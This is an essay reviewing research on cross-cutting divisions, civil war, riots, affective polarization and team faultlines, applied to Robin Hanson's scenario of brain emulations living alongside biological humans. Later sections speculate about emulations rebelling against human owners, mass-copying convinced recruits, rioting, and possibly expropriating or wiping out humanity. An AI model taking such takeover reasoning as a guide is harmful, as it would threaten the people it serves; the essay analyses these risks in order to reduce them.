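Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, added two more divisions. Using surveys from 102 countries, they measured how far class, region and religion each cut across ethnicity. Where all three cut across it, a civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin. If a country with aligned divisions had a 3 per cent chance of civil war in a given year, a twelvefold reduction would lower it to 0.25 per cent.

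Selway (2017), in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict*, reviewed 51 studies of inequality between groups. This inequality is high when ethnicity and income are aligned and low when they cross. He concluded that the only certain finding was that economic and political inequality between a country's ethnic groups makes civil war more likely. Income mattered most when the groups also lived in separate regions and had different religions. This is a bad sign for Hanson's scenario, in which most emulations would be much poorer than most biological humans, live in separate cities and think a thousand times faster.

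### Why poor groups that live together are easier to recruit

A rebel may be killed, and people who stay home benefit from a victory as much as those who fought. So a rebel leader has to give people a reason to join and make it hard for them to refuse.

Poverty makes recruitment easier because it makes a shared grievance easy to see and because recruits who earn little give up little by leaving their jobs. Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, argues that inequality between groups may also make the poorer group more cohesive.

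Living in one region helps with the second because neighbours put pressure on one another, and it also gives rebels places to hide from the government. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft adds that a group already occupying a territory has better reason to think it can win control of it, and often believes it has a historical right to the land.

Each advantage helps a leader more when the leader also has the other. Suppose a group has 100,000 adults, rich and poor are equally likely to live within the leader's reach, and only poor adults within reach will consider joining. If 90 per cent are poor and 80 per cent are within reach, the leader has 72,000 potential recruits. Scattering the group so that only 20 per cent are within reach cuts this to 18,000. If only half of the scattered group is poor, the number falls to 10,000.

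Rich groups sometimes fight too. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) compared about 450 ethnic groups and found that both richer and poorer groups were more likely to fight than groups close to the national average. A rich group may want its own state so that the government can't redistribute its wealth. A later study that estimated wealth partly from satellite images of night lights found the link for poor groups, so the danger from rich ones is less certain. If rich groups are more likely to fight, the rebels in Hanson's scenario might be biological humans trying to protect their investments.

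### Rich and poor within the same group

In *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, Siroky and Hechter (2016) asked why some countries have ethnic wars and others have class wars. They predicted ethnic conflict where wealth differs a lot between ethnic groups but little within them, and class conflict where the groups are about equally rich but each has rich and poor members. Data from over 100 countries supported both predictions.

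By this account, biological humans are most at risk if nearly all emulations are equally poor and nearly all humans live on investments. A few rich emulation clans would not change this risk much. Class could replace substrate as the main line of conflict only if many humans were poor and many emulations were rich.

It is less clear what happens if a group is much poorer than another but also very unequal itself. This matters for emulations because inequality among clans is an internal division. Selway's review describes a study of 141 ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa. Inequality between groups made a group more likely to stage a coup only if its own members were fairly equal. Members divided by class may be unable to agree on a coup, or may fight each other instead.

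But the review also lists a worldwide study that found the opposite for ethnic conflict. Groups with more internal inequality were more likely to fight, especially if inequality between groups gave them a motive. This is possibly because an unequal group has rich members who can pay for a rebellion and poor members who will fight for a wage. Rich emulation clans might therefore finance an attack on humans by poor clans instead of preventing it.

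### Muslims and Christians in Indonesia

Riots differ from wars, and Gubler and colleagues expected cross-cutting divisions to make riots worse. They studied Indonesia after the fall of its dictator, Suharto, in 1998. About 87 per cent of Indonesians are Muslim and 10 per cent are Christian. The researchers used a database of violence, compiled largely from local newspapers, that covers 15 provinces with just over half of the country's population. They counted incidents of Muslim–Christian violence and the resulting deaths in each of 246 districts (regencies) between 1997 and 2014.

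They also calculated two CC scores for each regency from health surveys. One measured how far religion cut across five income levels. The other measured how far religion cut across place, and was 0 if Muslims and Christians lived in completely separate villages or neighbourhoods. Their statistical models covered the 175 regencies with complete data, and allowed for differences between provinces and for each regency's religious diversity.

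The table shows the factor by which the models' predicted incidents and deaths change when a score rises by one standard deviation (0.2 for income and 0.3 for place). A number below 1 means fewer.

| What cuts across religion | Incidents, 1997–2014 | Deaths, 1997–2014 | Incidents, 1997–2003 | Deaths, 1997–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 16 | 1.0 | 13 |
| Place, in cities | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
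| Place, in rural areas | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each of these figures is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the model's coefficient times the rise in the score. For income and deaths over the whole period, the coefficient is 13.926 and the rise is 0.2, which gives about 16. Gubler and colleagues print 7.57, which doesn't follow from their formula.

Incidents were no more frequent in regencies where religion and income crossed, but the violence there was much deadlier. The paper's introduction, by contrast, says that crossing makes riots more likely as well as larger. In cities, incidents and deaths were both higher where Muslims and Christians lived in the same neighbourhoods. Mixed rural villages had less violence, but this was clear only up to 2003, the period when most of the killing took place. In the calmer years after 2003, none of these effects was statistically significant.

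### Why equality might make riots deadlier

Gubler and colleagues consider a prosperous majority. If the minority is poor, only poor members of the majority compete with it for jobs. If the minority is equally prosperous, it competes for jobs at every level, and members of the majority may also see its success as a threat to their way of life. Suppose 90 per cent of people belong to the majority, and a third of that majority is poor. With a poor minority, the potential rioters are the minority and the poor part of the majority, or 40 per cent of the population. With a prosperous minority, the potential rioters could include the entire majority.

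In 1921, for example, white people of all classes attacked Greenwood, a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, and burned it down. Richer attackers helped supply machine guns.

In Poso, on the island of Sulawesi, Christians had long held most government jobs. Muslim migrants had gained more of these jobs by the 1990s, and some grew cocoa, which was becoming more profitable. Then the Asian financial crisis pushed unemployment as high as 50 per cent. The two groups were competing for a powerful district post when large riots began in 1998.

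The danger in Poso may have come from a change in which group was ahead, rather than from equality itself. Gubler and colleagues admit they can't separate the two, and wonder whether groups that had been equally rich for a century would behave the same way. The distinction matters for emulations because their position relative to humans could change completely within a few years.

They explain the difference between cities and villages by pointing out that city neighbours often don't know each other. A Muslim and a Christian family in the same apartment building may have different friends and attend different events. One family's cooking smells or noisy wedding can then seem like an insult, and nobody knows both families well enough to calm things down or stop a rumour. In a mixed village, people know and depend on one another. The worst rural violence took place in North Maluku, where Muslims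 and Christians lived in separate villages. In October 1999, Christians destroyed 16 Muslim villages and forced about 16,000 people to flee, and revenge attacks brought the death toll to almost 2,000.

Living in a mixed city doesn't have to be dangerous. Ashutosh Varshney, one of the researchers, had earlier found that the Indian cities that avoided riots were those where Hindus and Muslims had built ties. Such ties resemble the in-law ties Gluckman described more closely than living on the same street does.

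### How much to trust the riot results

The size of the income effect is hard to believe. Taken literally, the model implies that a regency where religion and income crossed perfectly would have over a million times as many deaths as one where they were fully aligned. Most regencies had no Muslim–Christian violence at all, while one had nearly a third of the deaths and one, possibly the same one, had about 40 per cent of the incidents. A few exceptional regencies could therefore strongly influence the estimates.

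The income score also doesn't show which group is richer. It is equally low whether Christians are much poorer or much richer than Muslims, but under the theory these situations should have different effects. The researchers didn't test whether people felt threatened or whether neighbours knew each other.

Some of the surveys took place after the worst riots, so the riots may have changed the scores. A mob that burned the richer group's shops would have made the two groups more equal. In the countryside, violence that drove people out of mixed villages would have made it look as if separate villages had caused the violence. In cities, the error might instead make mixed neighbourhoods look less dangerous than they really were. The scores differed little between surveys, which makes large errors of this kind less likely.

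Other studies of Indonesia have had different results. In *Horizontal Inequality and Communal Violence*, Mancini (2008) measured inequality between groups by child mortality and linked greater inequality to more violence. Selway compares eight Indonesian studies. Three find that inequality between groups increases violence, two find that it reduces violence, and the other three find no clear effect or mixed effects. One of the mixed results may explain some of the disagreement. Unequal access to water was associated with more violence but unequal malnutrition with less, perhaps because people blame the authorities for a bad water supply but see food as a private matter. If so, emulations might resent a law that rationed their electricity more than a landlord who overcharged them for it.

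Fjelde and Østby's *Socioeconomic Inequality and Communal Conflict* (2014) studied violence between groups in sub-Saharan Africa. Inequality made such violence more likely, particularly where a region's largest group was very badly off. Bulutgil and Prasad (2022), in *Inequality, elections, and communal riots in India*, argue that politicians may use riots to make voters care more about ethnicity. If so, cross-cutting divisions might lead to riots, because politicians who rely on one religious group would have to work harder to keep its members thinking about religion.

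### How much to trust the civil war results

The civil war studies agree more, but they are not independent, since all three main tests of crossing use scores that Selway compiled. Civil wars are also rare. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 that began worldwide between 1945 and 1999, which is a small number for separating the effects of class, region, religion, national income and other possible causes.

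Most countries have one score for the whole period. Selway found that scores for religion and ethnicity changed little in countries with repeated surveys, but incomes can change much faster. Countries at war are also hard to survey. War can drive groups apart or impoverish one of them. *The Conflict–Inequality Trap* (2019), a background paper for the United Nations, reports that researchers know very little about how large these effects are. Some of the twelvefold difference could therefore be a result of war.

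The kind of division also matters. In *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil War* (2017), Bormann, Cederman and Vogt compared each country's dominant ethnic group with its other groups between 1946 and 2009. They found that armed conflict was more likely between groups that spoke different languages than between groups with different religions. Toft objected that the study counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt replied in *Getting Religion Wrong* (2024) that when they used Toft's list of wars with at least 1,000 deaths, language still predicted war in three of four models, and religion did not predict it better than language in any of them.

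The researchers say their data can't show which difference matters more when two groups differ in both language and religion. Similarly, if every emulation were poor and every human rich, nobody could tell from a conflict between them whether substrate or wealth had caused it, or whether making them equally rich would end it.

Newer research has also looked for the steps between inequality and war. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces events in 15 countries or regions where war broke out after the Cold War. In nine, people had organised around grievances before the war, as the recruitment argument predicts. The other six fit the argument less well. *Choosing tactics* (2023) points out that most statistical studies of civil war ignore nonviolent conflict, so a country full of strikes and protests may count as peaceful. This omission matters here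 because emulations that did most of the world's work could do humans great harm just by refusing to do it.

### Rebellions and riots by emulations

A long campaign by emulations to take over human-owned land, or to overthrow a government that protected human property, would resemble an organised rebellion. It would need many participants who kept secrets and accepted the risk of deletion if they lost. The civil war studies suggest such a campaign would be less likely if emulations and biological humans were about equally rich and lived in the same places.

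Cross-cutting divisions are supposed to prevent rebellion by making recruitment hard, but copying could make it easier. A leader who persuaded one capable emulation and controlled enough hardware could make ten thousand copies of it, all already convinced. The divisions would then protect humans only if capable emulations had ties to humans that made them refuse to join. An emulation with close human friends might be hard to persuade, and at first its copies would care about the same friends.

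Other dangers are more like riots. After a blackout, a human crowd might wreck a data centre that it blamed for using too much electricity. Emulations might lock all the humans in a city out of their bank accounts after hearing that a human landlord had deleted an emulation tenant. Neither attack needs long preparation, so difficulty in recruiting would do little to prevent it.

Selway describes a model by Michael Gross in which each person joins a riot once enough other people have joined. In an ordinary crowd, some people join early and others join only after nearly everyone else has. Copies of the same person would probably join at about the same point, so a clan might stay out of a riot completely until thousands of its members joined at once. Among emulations running at a thousand times human speed, an hour of rumours and arguments would take 3.6 seconds, which is too fast for human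 police to respond, though emulated police might.

Housing emulations near humans would not be enough to prevent a split. Fast emulations in a data centre could hardly talk to humans living on the same street. Slower emulations could belong to the same associations as humans, which is closer to what Varshney found in the peaceful Indian cities.

The target of violence may depend on the grievance. In *Choosing Whom to Target*, Hillesund (2019) expects groups without political power to attack the government. She expects economic disadvantage to increase the risk of violence against both the government and other ethnic groups. Giving emulations the vote might therefore protect the state without protecting rich humans.

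Equal wealth would make it harder to recruit emulations for a rebellion, but the Indonesian results suggest that it might not prevent riots. A comfortable emulation majority could still resent an equally comfortable human minority, particularly if both were bidding for the same land and electricity. They might compete less for jobs, since most humans would have retired.

However, the Indonesian theory compares societies whose groups are equal with societies that have a prosperous majority and a poor minority. Hanson's scenario has a poor majority of emulations and a rich minority of humans. Gubler and colleagues have no data on such a society, but they expect it to be the most violent kind, because the aggrieved group is also the larger one. They also expect cross-cutting divisions to reduce riots where the majority is poor. So even on their theory, narrowing the gap between poor emulations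 and rich humans should make riots less likely, at least until the emulations are prosperous too.

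## When divisions line up: evidence from political parties and work teams

Civil wars and riots are too rare to show much about how hostility builds. Dislike between supporters of rival parties is far more common, and surveys have measured it for decades. Political scientists call it affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other. American surveys ask people to rate both main parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Bergeron-Boutin (2024), in *Measuring Social Sorting and Its Association With Affective Polarization*, reports that the average gap among party supporters grew from 25 points in 1980 to 52 in 2020. Most of the change came from the other party's average rating, which fell from 47 to 19.

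One suspected cause of hostility between political parties is social sorting, in which party membership lines up with other identities such as religion, race or region. If sorting does make parties dislike each other more, emulations and biological humans might also grow more hostile to each other as differences in speed, wealth and work lined up with the division between them.

### How people picture their own groups

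Social identity complexity depends on how much people think their groups overlap. Sonia Roccas and Marilynn Brewer, who proposed the idea in 2002, described four ways of combining two group memberships. A Catholic doctor might count only other Catholic doctors as "us". She might count all Catholics as "us" and think of medicine as just her job. She might feel like a doctor at the hospital and a Catholic at church. Or she might count all doctors and all Catholics as "us", which is the most complex of the four and should make her the most tolerant.

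People find it hard to think of two groups separately when the groups have nearly the same members. Harteveld (2021), in *Ticking all the boxes?*, gives the example of someone who thinks of Green party supporters as highly educated city people. To a rural voter without a degree, they are outsiders by party, education and where they live. If he knew some rural Greens, the party would seem less uniform and threatening. This overlap can also bring old prejudices into politics, because a voter who already dislikes city people has another reason to dislike the Greens.

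### Party and ideology in the United States

In *I Disrespectfully Agree*, Mason (2015) studied the alignment between people's party and whether they call themselves liberal or conservative. Mason treated these labels as identities because they often don't match people's views on particular policies. The sorting score measures this alignment from 0 to 1 by multiplying three things: how well a person's label matches their party, how strongly they identify with the party, and how strongly liberal or conservative they call themselves.

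In 9,858 survey responses, the most sorted people showed more bias between the parties than the least sorted, by 43 per cent of the whole scale. The difference between people with the most extreme and the mildest opinions on six issues, such as abortion and defence spending, was only 12 per cent of the scale. But someone with extreme left-wing views on three issues and extreme right-wing views on the other three would count as extreme without being far from either party, so the second figure doesn't show that disagreement has little effect on bias.

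The 43 per cent partly reflects party loyalty, because the sorting score includes it. Mason therefore compared strong partisans with each other. Those with the lowest sorting scores had a 32 per cent chance of feeling angry at the other party's presidential candidate, compared with 55 per cent for those with the highest.

A stricter test compared people matched on education, age, sex, race, religious habits and opinions. When the matched people also shared an ideological label, average bias was 0.26 among the well sorted and 0.10 among the rest. When they shared a party instead, the averages were 0.27 and 0.23, and the difference in anger was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent effect of alignment may therefore be an effect of attachment to a party.

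The most persuasive data come from a survey that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1996. About a quarter of them had become more sorted by 1996, and Mason looked at the 105 of them who answered every relevant question both times. The share who felt angry at the other party's candidate rose from 39 to 74 per cent, and average bias rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but their opinions did not become significantly more extreme. If emulations reacted the same way, they could become more hostile to humans without disagreeing with them more.

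Still, this group had only 105 people, and some of their anger was about the particular candidates, although anger rose more in this group than among voters generally. The order of events is also unclear, because a voter who came to loathe one candidate might have embraced the rival party and its label as a result.

### Who stays calm

Mason (2016) covered more identities in *A Cross-Cutting Calm*. She asked 1,100 American adults how strongly they identified as Democrats or Republicans, as liberals or conservatives, and as Black, evangelical, secular or supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement. Each person then read one of four invented blog posts. Two predicted an easy win in the 2012 election, one for the reader's own party and one for the other party. The remaining two predicted success for one side's policies without naming a party.

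Highly sorted people reacted with more anger to both threats and more enthusiasm to both pieces of good news. But people whose identities cut across party lines stood out more, because the posts bothered them so little. The highly sorted were not unusually angry compared with strong partisans or people with extreme opinions. This suggests that alignment does harm mostly by leaving fewer people who stay calm. An emulation with human relatives and a human business partner might stay calm about a rumour that infuriated its colleagues.

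Mason assigned the posts at random but could not assign people's identities, so the calm people may have been calm for reasons other than their identities. The study also didn't measure the emotions of anyone who had read nothing, so we can't tell how much of the difference between sorted and unsorted people existed before they read the posts.

Bergeron-Boutin also objects to how the study matched identities to parties. It linked Black identity with the Democrats and evangelical identity with the Republicans, and gave them equal weight, so a Black evangelical Democrat would count as torn between the parties. But about 94 per cent of Black born-again Christians in a 2016 survey were Democrats, so their religion hardly seems to pull them toward the Republicans.

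### Forty countries and a Dutch panel

Harteveld looked for the same pattern in 119 elections in 40 countries between 1996 and 2018. The sorting score is the average of four values of Cramér's V, the statistic that Selway subtracts from 1 to get CC. The four values measure how closely party support follows income, education, region and religion. A country with a V of 0.3 on all four would score 0.3, while one with 0.9 on religion and 0 on the rest would score only 0.225.

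Voters disliked rival parties more when their country was more sorted than usual for that country. A one standard deviation increase in sorting was associated with a 0.37 standard deviation increase in affective polarization, and the association for ideological distance between the parties was about as large. When Harteveld used only the highest of the four values, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Several moderate alignments may therefore polarize people more than a single strong one. This is a bad sign for a society in which emulations and biological humans differ in speed, wealth and place of residence all at once.

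But countries that were more sorted on average were not more polarized than others. The scores may be hard to compare between countries, or other national differences may mask the effect. The result within countries is also a little fragile. When the test left out one country at a time, the p-value rose to 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The second half of the study followed 8,205 Dutch people for up to ten years, from 2008 to 2018. Harteveld measured how well each person fitted their party, meaning how well their age, education, income and type of neighbourhood predicted the party they supported. Someone's fit could change because they switched parties or because the party's supporters changed. In years when people fitted their party better, they felt more strongly for and against the parties.

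The size of this effect is uncertain. Harteveld reports a standardized effect of 0.66 for changes in a person's sorting and 0.11 for changes in how far left or right they were. For differences between people, the effects are 0.04 for sorting and 0.25 for how far left or right they were. The gap between 0.66 and 0.04 is odd, because Harteveld describes the effect of sorting differences between people, in the text, as only somewhat smaller than the effect of changes within a person.

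Neither half of the study can show which came first. People who come to dislike their opponents may move to a party, church or town full of people like themselves, which would produce the same pattern. An emulation that already distrusted humans might likewise leave a mixed firm for one that employed only emulations.

### What people think or who they are

The preprint *The Rise of Affective Polarization* presents the strongest challenge to the sorting explanation. Using American data from 1952 to 2020, it measures demographic sorting (how closely party follows social characteristics) and attitudinal sorting (how closely party follows people's opinions) on comparable scales. Demographic sorting hardly increased over the period, and its link with affective polarization stayed about the same. Attitudinal sorting has risen a lot since 1972.

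The preprint estimates that demographic sorting accounts for at most 2.5 per cent of the rise in affective polarization since 1980, while attitudinal sorting can explain 53 to 63 per cent. It also draws on surveys that followed the same people over time and on a pooled analysis of earlier experiments, both of which suggest that attitudinal sorting increases hostility.

Other evidence supports this. Seo-young Silvia Kim and Jan Zilinsky tried to predict Americans' votes from race, education, income, age and gender. According to an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, they got about 63.5 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and the accuracy did not improve between 1952 and 2020. Meanwhile, *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) cites research in which the average correlation between party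 and opinions on issues rose by five percentage points per decade from 1972 to 2004.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an identity. The preprint classes people's feelings about social groups, and whether they call themselves liberal or conservative, as attitudes. Mason counts the liberal or conservative label as an identity, so the 53 to 63 per cent includes some of what Mason means by sorting. The preprint's result most weakens the claim that parties came to hate each other because their members' race, religion or income diverged.

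Bergeron-Boutin found much the same using a statistical model that predicts each person's party from race, gender, income, education, churchgoing and union membership. If the model gives someone a 90 per cent chance of being a Democrat and a 10 per cent chance of being a Republican, their sorting score is 0.8. The average score was 0.26 in 1972 and 0.36 in 2020. So the typical person in 2020 still had about a one in three chance of supporting the party their background did not suggest. With the liberal or conservative label added to the model, the average rose from 0.35 to 0.75.

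Sorting by background rose so little partly because old divisions faded while new ones grew. In 1972, people who went to church every week were only 3 percentage points less likely to be Democrats than people who never went. By 2020 the difference was 30 points. Meanwhile, the old division between Catholics, who were mostly Democrats, and mainline Protestants, who were mostly Republicans, has weakened.

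### A real effect that explains little of a trend

Alignment between divisions can matter at any given moment and still explain almost none of a change over time, if the alignment itself has barely changed. Its contribution to a trend is roughly its effect multiplied by how much alignment has increased.

In Bergeron-Boutin's data, the maximum sorting score is associated with 10.5 points more affective polarization than the minimum, or 5.0 points more after adjusting for race, education, age and other differences. The average score stayed between 0.26 and 0.36, so it can have risen by at most 0.10 since 1980. Sorting by background therefore explains at most about 1.05 points (10.5 × 0.10) of the 26.9-point rise in affective polarization, which is less than 4 per cent. With the adjusted effect of 5.0 points, it explains less than 2 per cent. The preprint's limit of 2.5 per cent falls between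 the two.

Adding ideology changes the result. The effect after similar adjustments is either 17.5 or 26.0 points, because the thesis gives one figure in its text and another in its table. Sorting increased by up to 0.40, so it could account for as much as 7 or 10 points, which is a quarter to nearly two fifths of the rise.

For emulations, the alignment of divisions might change much faster than it has in America. If Hanson is right about how fast humans would lose their jobs, the division by employer could go from perfectly crossing the boundary between emulations and biological humans to matching it in as little as five years. If the American effect carried over, which is a big assumption, going from no sorting to complete sorting would add 5 to 10 points of hostility on a 100-point scale. That increase is worth avoiding, but it is small next to the 52-point gap between American parties.

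It is also unclear whether each step toward alignment does equal harm. In the 1980 data, Bergeron-Boutin divided people into nine groups by sorting score. Average polarization was between 22 and 26 points in the eight less sorted groups and jumped to 35 in the most sorted. This is nearly the reverse of the 2016 experiment, where the least sorted people stood out. The most sorted Americans are also mostly Black Democrats, so the jump may have more to do with the history of race and party than with alignment in general. But the University of Vienna's *Social Sorting and Affective Polarization* (2025), a summary of a handbook chapter by Mason and Luca Versteegen, reports that sorting polarized mainly white Americans and had little effect on Black Americans.

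Surveys of people's actual backgrounds may also measure the wrong thing, since people react to the alignment they perceive. According to *The Group Theory of Parties*, Americans think that 38 per cent of Republicans belong to the richest 1 per cent of the population. The true figure could hardly be much above 3 per cent, even if everyone that rich were a Republican. Correcting such beliefs made people less hostile to the other party. In the invented population of 200 humans and 800 emulations, a quarter of the humans own no machines, but emulations might still think that all humans do. Meeting some of the humans who own none would help to correct that belief.

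Dislike of the other side doesn't always affect what people are willing to do. Bergeron-Boutin describes experiments in which David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) reduced affective polarization but found no effect on outcomes such as support for democratic norms. If dislike and support for norms are so loosely connected, emulations that felt cold toward humans might still respect human property.

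### Faultlines in work teams

Colleagues have to work together, while supporters of rival parties rarely do. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of group faultlines in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* (1998). A faultline is a line along which a team could split into subgroups because several traits divide its members in the same way. For example, a team of two older male engineers and two younger female accountants has a strong faultline. A team of an older male engineer, a younger female engineer, an older female accountant and a younger male accountant is just as diverse but harder to split in two.

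A faultline can stay inactive for years. Lau and Murnighan thought that it becomes active when something, such as a dispute over pay or retirement, makes the shared traits relevant. People then talk mainly to those who resemble them and hear mostly arguments they already accept, and the two subgroups drift apart.

One common way to measure a faultline's strength is to find the two-way split of a team that accounts for the largest share of the differences between members. Suppose a team has two fast emulations without property and two slow humans who own machines. Splitting it by substrate accounts for all the differences in substrate, speed and ownership, so the strength is 1. If one emulation bought a machine and one human sold theirs, the same split would no longer account for any of the difference in ownership. With the three traits weighted equally, the strength would fall to two thirds.

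A shared employer doesn't change this number, because all four work for the same firm and so employer can't divide the team in a new way. Employer crosses the substrate boundary in society as a whole, but within the firm everyone has it in common. Having an employer in common might still help. Matthew Levendusky found that Americans disliked the other party less when reminded that they were all Americans, for instance when interviewed around the Fourth of July. Later researchers found no effect of the holiday, though, so reminding colleagues that they share an employer might not achieve much either.

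Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel's *Demographic Faultlines* (2011) pooled 39 studies of 4,366 teams. Teams with stronger faultlines had more conflict over the work and between people. They were also less cohesive, performed worse and were somewhat less satisfied. These links were stronger in laboratory studies than in real workplaces, where colleagues have more time to get used to each other and managers can step in. Differences in sex and race contributed more to faultlines than differences in age, education or length of service, and the difference between emulations and biological humans would be at least as fixed as sex or race.

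### How a divided team can reunite

Michael Mäs, Andreas Flache, Károly Takács and Karen Jehn asked what happens to such teams over time. Their paper, *In the Short Term We Divide, in the Long Term We Unite* (2013), uses a computer simulation in which team members discuss an issue. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each member has fixed demographic traits and remembers a few arguments for or against some proposal. The balance of these arguments is the member's opinion.
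2. The program picks a member and a conversation partner. The more traits and opinions two members share, the more likely they are to talk.
3. The partner passes on an argument. The listener remembers it and forgets an older one.
4. The listener's opinion changes to match the new balance of arguments, which makes the listener more similar to some members and less similar to others. The program then picks another pair, and repeats this many times.

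In the simulation, teams with strong faultlines can split into opposing camps even though no member dislikes another or moves away from an opponent's view. They split because similar people keep giving each other the same arguments. But in the long run, a team reunites if it has members who share traits with both subgroups. Mäs and colleagues call these members crisscrossing actors. They resemble the Nuer husbands Gluckman described, who had relatives on both sides of a feud.

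A made-up team shows why such a member matters. It has four slow humans who own machines, three fast emulations who don't, and one slow emulation who owns hers. Suppose all the humans have come to favour a proposal and all the emulations oppose it. If similarity is the share of four features (substrate, speed, ownership and opinion) that two members have in common, a fast emulation and a human now have zero similarity, so they never talk, and without the slow emulation the split would be permanent.

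The slow emulation shares two features with each fast emulation (substrate and opinion) and two with each human (speed and ownership). If her chance of talking to someone is proportional to similarity, there is a four in seven chance that her next partner will be human. In that case she hears an argument in favour, which she may later repeat to a fast emulation. This means the split can now end at any time. Full agreement is permanent, because once everyone remembers only arguments on one side, nobody can raise one for the other. So given enough conversations, the team will end up agreeing.

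### Fast tenants and slow owners

The condition of "enough conversations" is hard to meet when three of the eight members think a thousand times faster than the rest. While a human and a slow emulation talk for ten minutes, each fast emulation has time for a thousand ten-minute conversations with other fast emulations. If the team needed a hundred ten-minute conversations across the divide to reunite, and held them one after another, they would take about 17 hours, which the fast emulations would experience as nearly two years of hearing mostly their own side.

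The slow emulation in the example would also be a poor go-between, because her fast colleagues could hardly talk to her. An emulation that could change speed would do better, since it could slow down for a morning with the humans and then speed up to report back. But for each hour it spent at human speed, its fast colleagues would live through almost six weeks.

The simulation also suggests that a few such members could be enough, which is more encouraging than the additive pattern in the laboratory experiments. Under that pattern, an emulation would think better of its human colleagues but no better of other humans. In the simulation, one well-placed member can change the opinions of people who never speak to the other side. But the simulation is a model of how arguments spread, and its listeners accept whatever they hear. Real team members might distrust someone who spends so much time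 with the other side.

The biggest difference is that nobody in the simulation has anything to gain or lose. A human who lives on rent and an emulation that pays it could hear all of each other's arguments and still disagree, because any cut in the rent takes money from one and gives it to the other. Contact between them might not help much. According to the University of Vienna's summary of Mason and Versteegen's chapter, contact reduces prejudice if the people involved have equal status and common goals, and if institutions support it, but a tenant who could be switched off for missing a payment does not have equal status with the landlord.

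Suppose that speed, wealth and neighbourhood all divide emulations from humans in one city, but the law guarantees every emulation enough hardware to live on, paid for by a tax that humans accept. In a second city, humans and emulations are mixed in every firm and income group, but the owner of a machine may delete any emulation running on it. The American evidence on attitudes suggests that the second city would be more hostile, because people there disagree about something that could end some of their lives. If the alignment of divisions mattered most, the first city would be more hostile.

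In Hanson's scenario, divisions would line up and interests would conflict at the same time, but some remedies would address only one of these problems. Putting humans and emulations in the same teams would make the divisions line up less, but it wouldn't change the rent that emulations pay. Letting emulations buy the machines they run on would reduce both problems, because some emulations would be on the owners' side and fewer tenants would have a reason to complain.

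Sorting also often follows when a previously marginalised group wins political representation, as Mason and Versteegen point out. If emulations founded a party to demand the right to own themselves, party and substrate would line up almost perfectly. Banning the party to prevent this would leave the grievance in place and remove a peaceful way of settling it.

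## Would emulations act as one bloc? The arguments so far

The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan debated in 2016 whether emulations would turn on biological humans. Hanson saw some hope that emulations would leave humans alone. Caplan thought that if emulations were as human as Hanson assumed, they would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met.

### A reasonable hope

Hanson compares humans in an emulation economy to retired people today. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would endanger the laws and markets that everybody relies on and because most workers know some retirees. Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that emulations would treat humans the same way if they relied on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones, and kept many direct social ties to humans. Emulations could split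 into dozens of rival clans and firms without meeting either condition.

Hanson's own description casts doubt on the social ties. In a passage Caplan reprinted in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson describes humans as mostly outsiders to the emulation economy. They can phone emulations or meet them in virtual reality, but only at human speed. If a woman called her emulated brother every Sunday and he ran at a thousand times her speed, he would experience about 19 years between calls.

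Caplan expects emulations to develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations. He wrote at Econlib that this could lead to "plausibly genocidal" conflict once humans are reduced to a rich, idle minority.

Emulations might not drift away from humans so quickly. Hanson expects few emulated children, so most emulations would remember growing up as humans. An employer could also keep making new workers from a copy saved soon after the scan, and the newest workers would then remember human life best, though employers might prefer copies with a few centuries of experience. Hanson also thinks emulations from large clans would feel like expatriates among other clans, because each would have perhaps billions of near-twins to go home to. Such emulations might identify much more with their clan than with emulations as a group.

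Caplan doesn't expect the conflict, because he thinks employers would copy docile, "robot-like" people. He thinks such emulations would care about their owners' interests, own nothing and never form clans. Hanson answered in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knew were nothing like this. He said Caplan had so far cited no research showing that docile workers produce more, and asked him for some.

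If emulations were that docile, their divisions would hardly matter. But it would be dangerous to build a society on that assumption. Every owner would be human and every emulation would be property, so if the emulations turned out to be less docile than expected, they would all share a grievance against their human owners.

### Half a per cent per generation

Caplan also argued at Econlib that, because emulations experience millennia in one human year, even a 0.5 per cent chance of each generation expropriating humanity would mean a chance of around 40 per cent per human year.

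To check this, start with the chance that a generation leaves humans alone, which is 0.995. The chance that *n* generations in a row do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so

risk in a year = 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

This reaches 40 per cent when *n* is about 102. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year contains 40 generations of 25 years, and the risk is 18 per cent. To reach Caplan's figure, emulations would have to run at about 2,550 times human speed or have generations of less than ten years.

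| Speed | Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,550 times human | 25 years | 102 | 40% |
| 1,000 times human | 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 1,000 times human | 200 years | 5 | 2.5% |

The last row is there because it's unclear what counts as a generation of emulations. If emulations work for a few centuries before retiring, as Hanson expects, a new generation might take over only every 200 years.

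Hanson did not dispute the calculation, but replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had mistaken a reasonable hope for a promise. He added that the age of emulations might last only a year or two, and that he could say little about what came afterwards. Caplan then asked at Econlib whether his argument was wrong, and if so why, since it implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year in.

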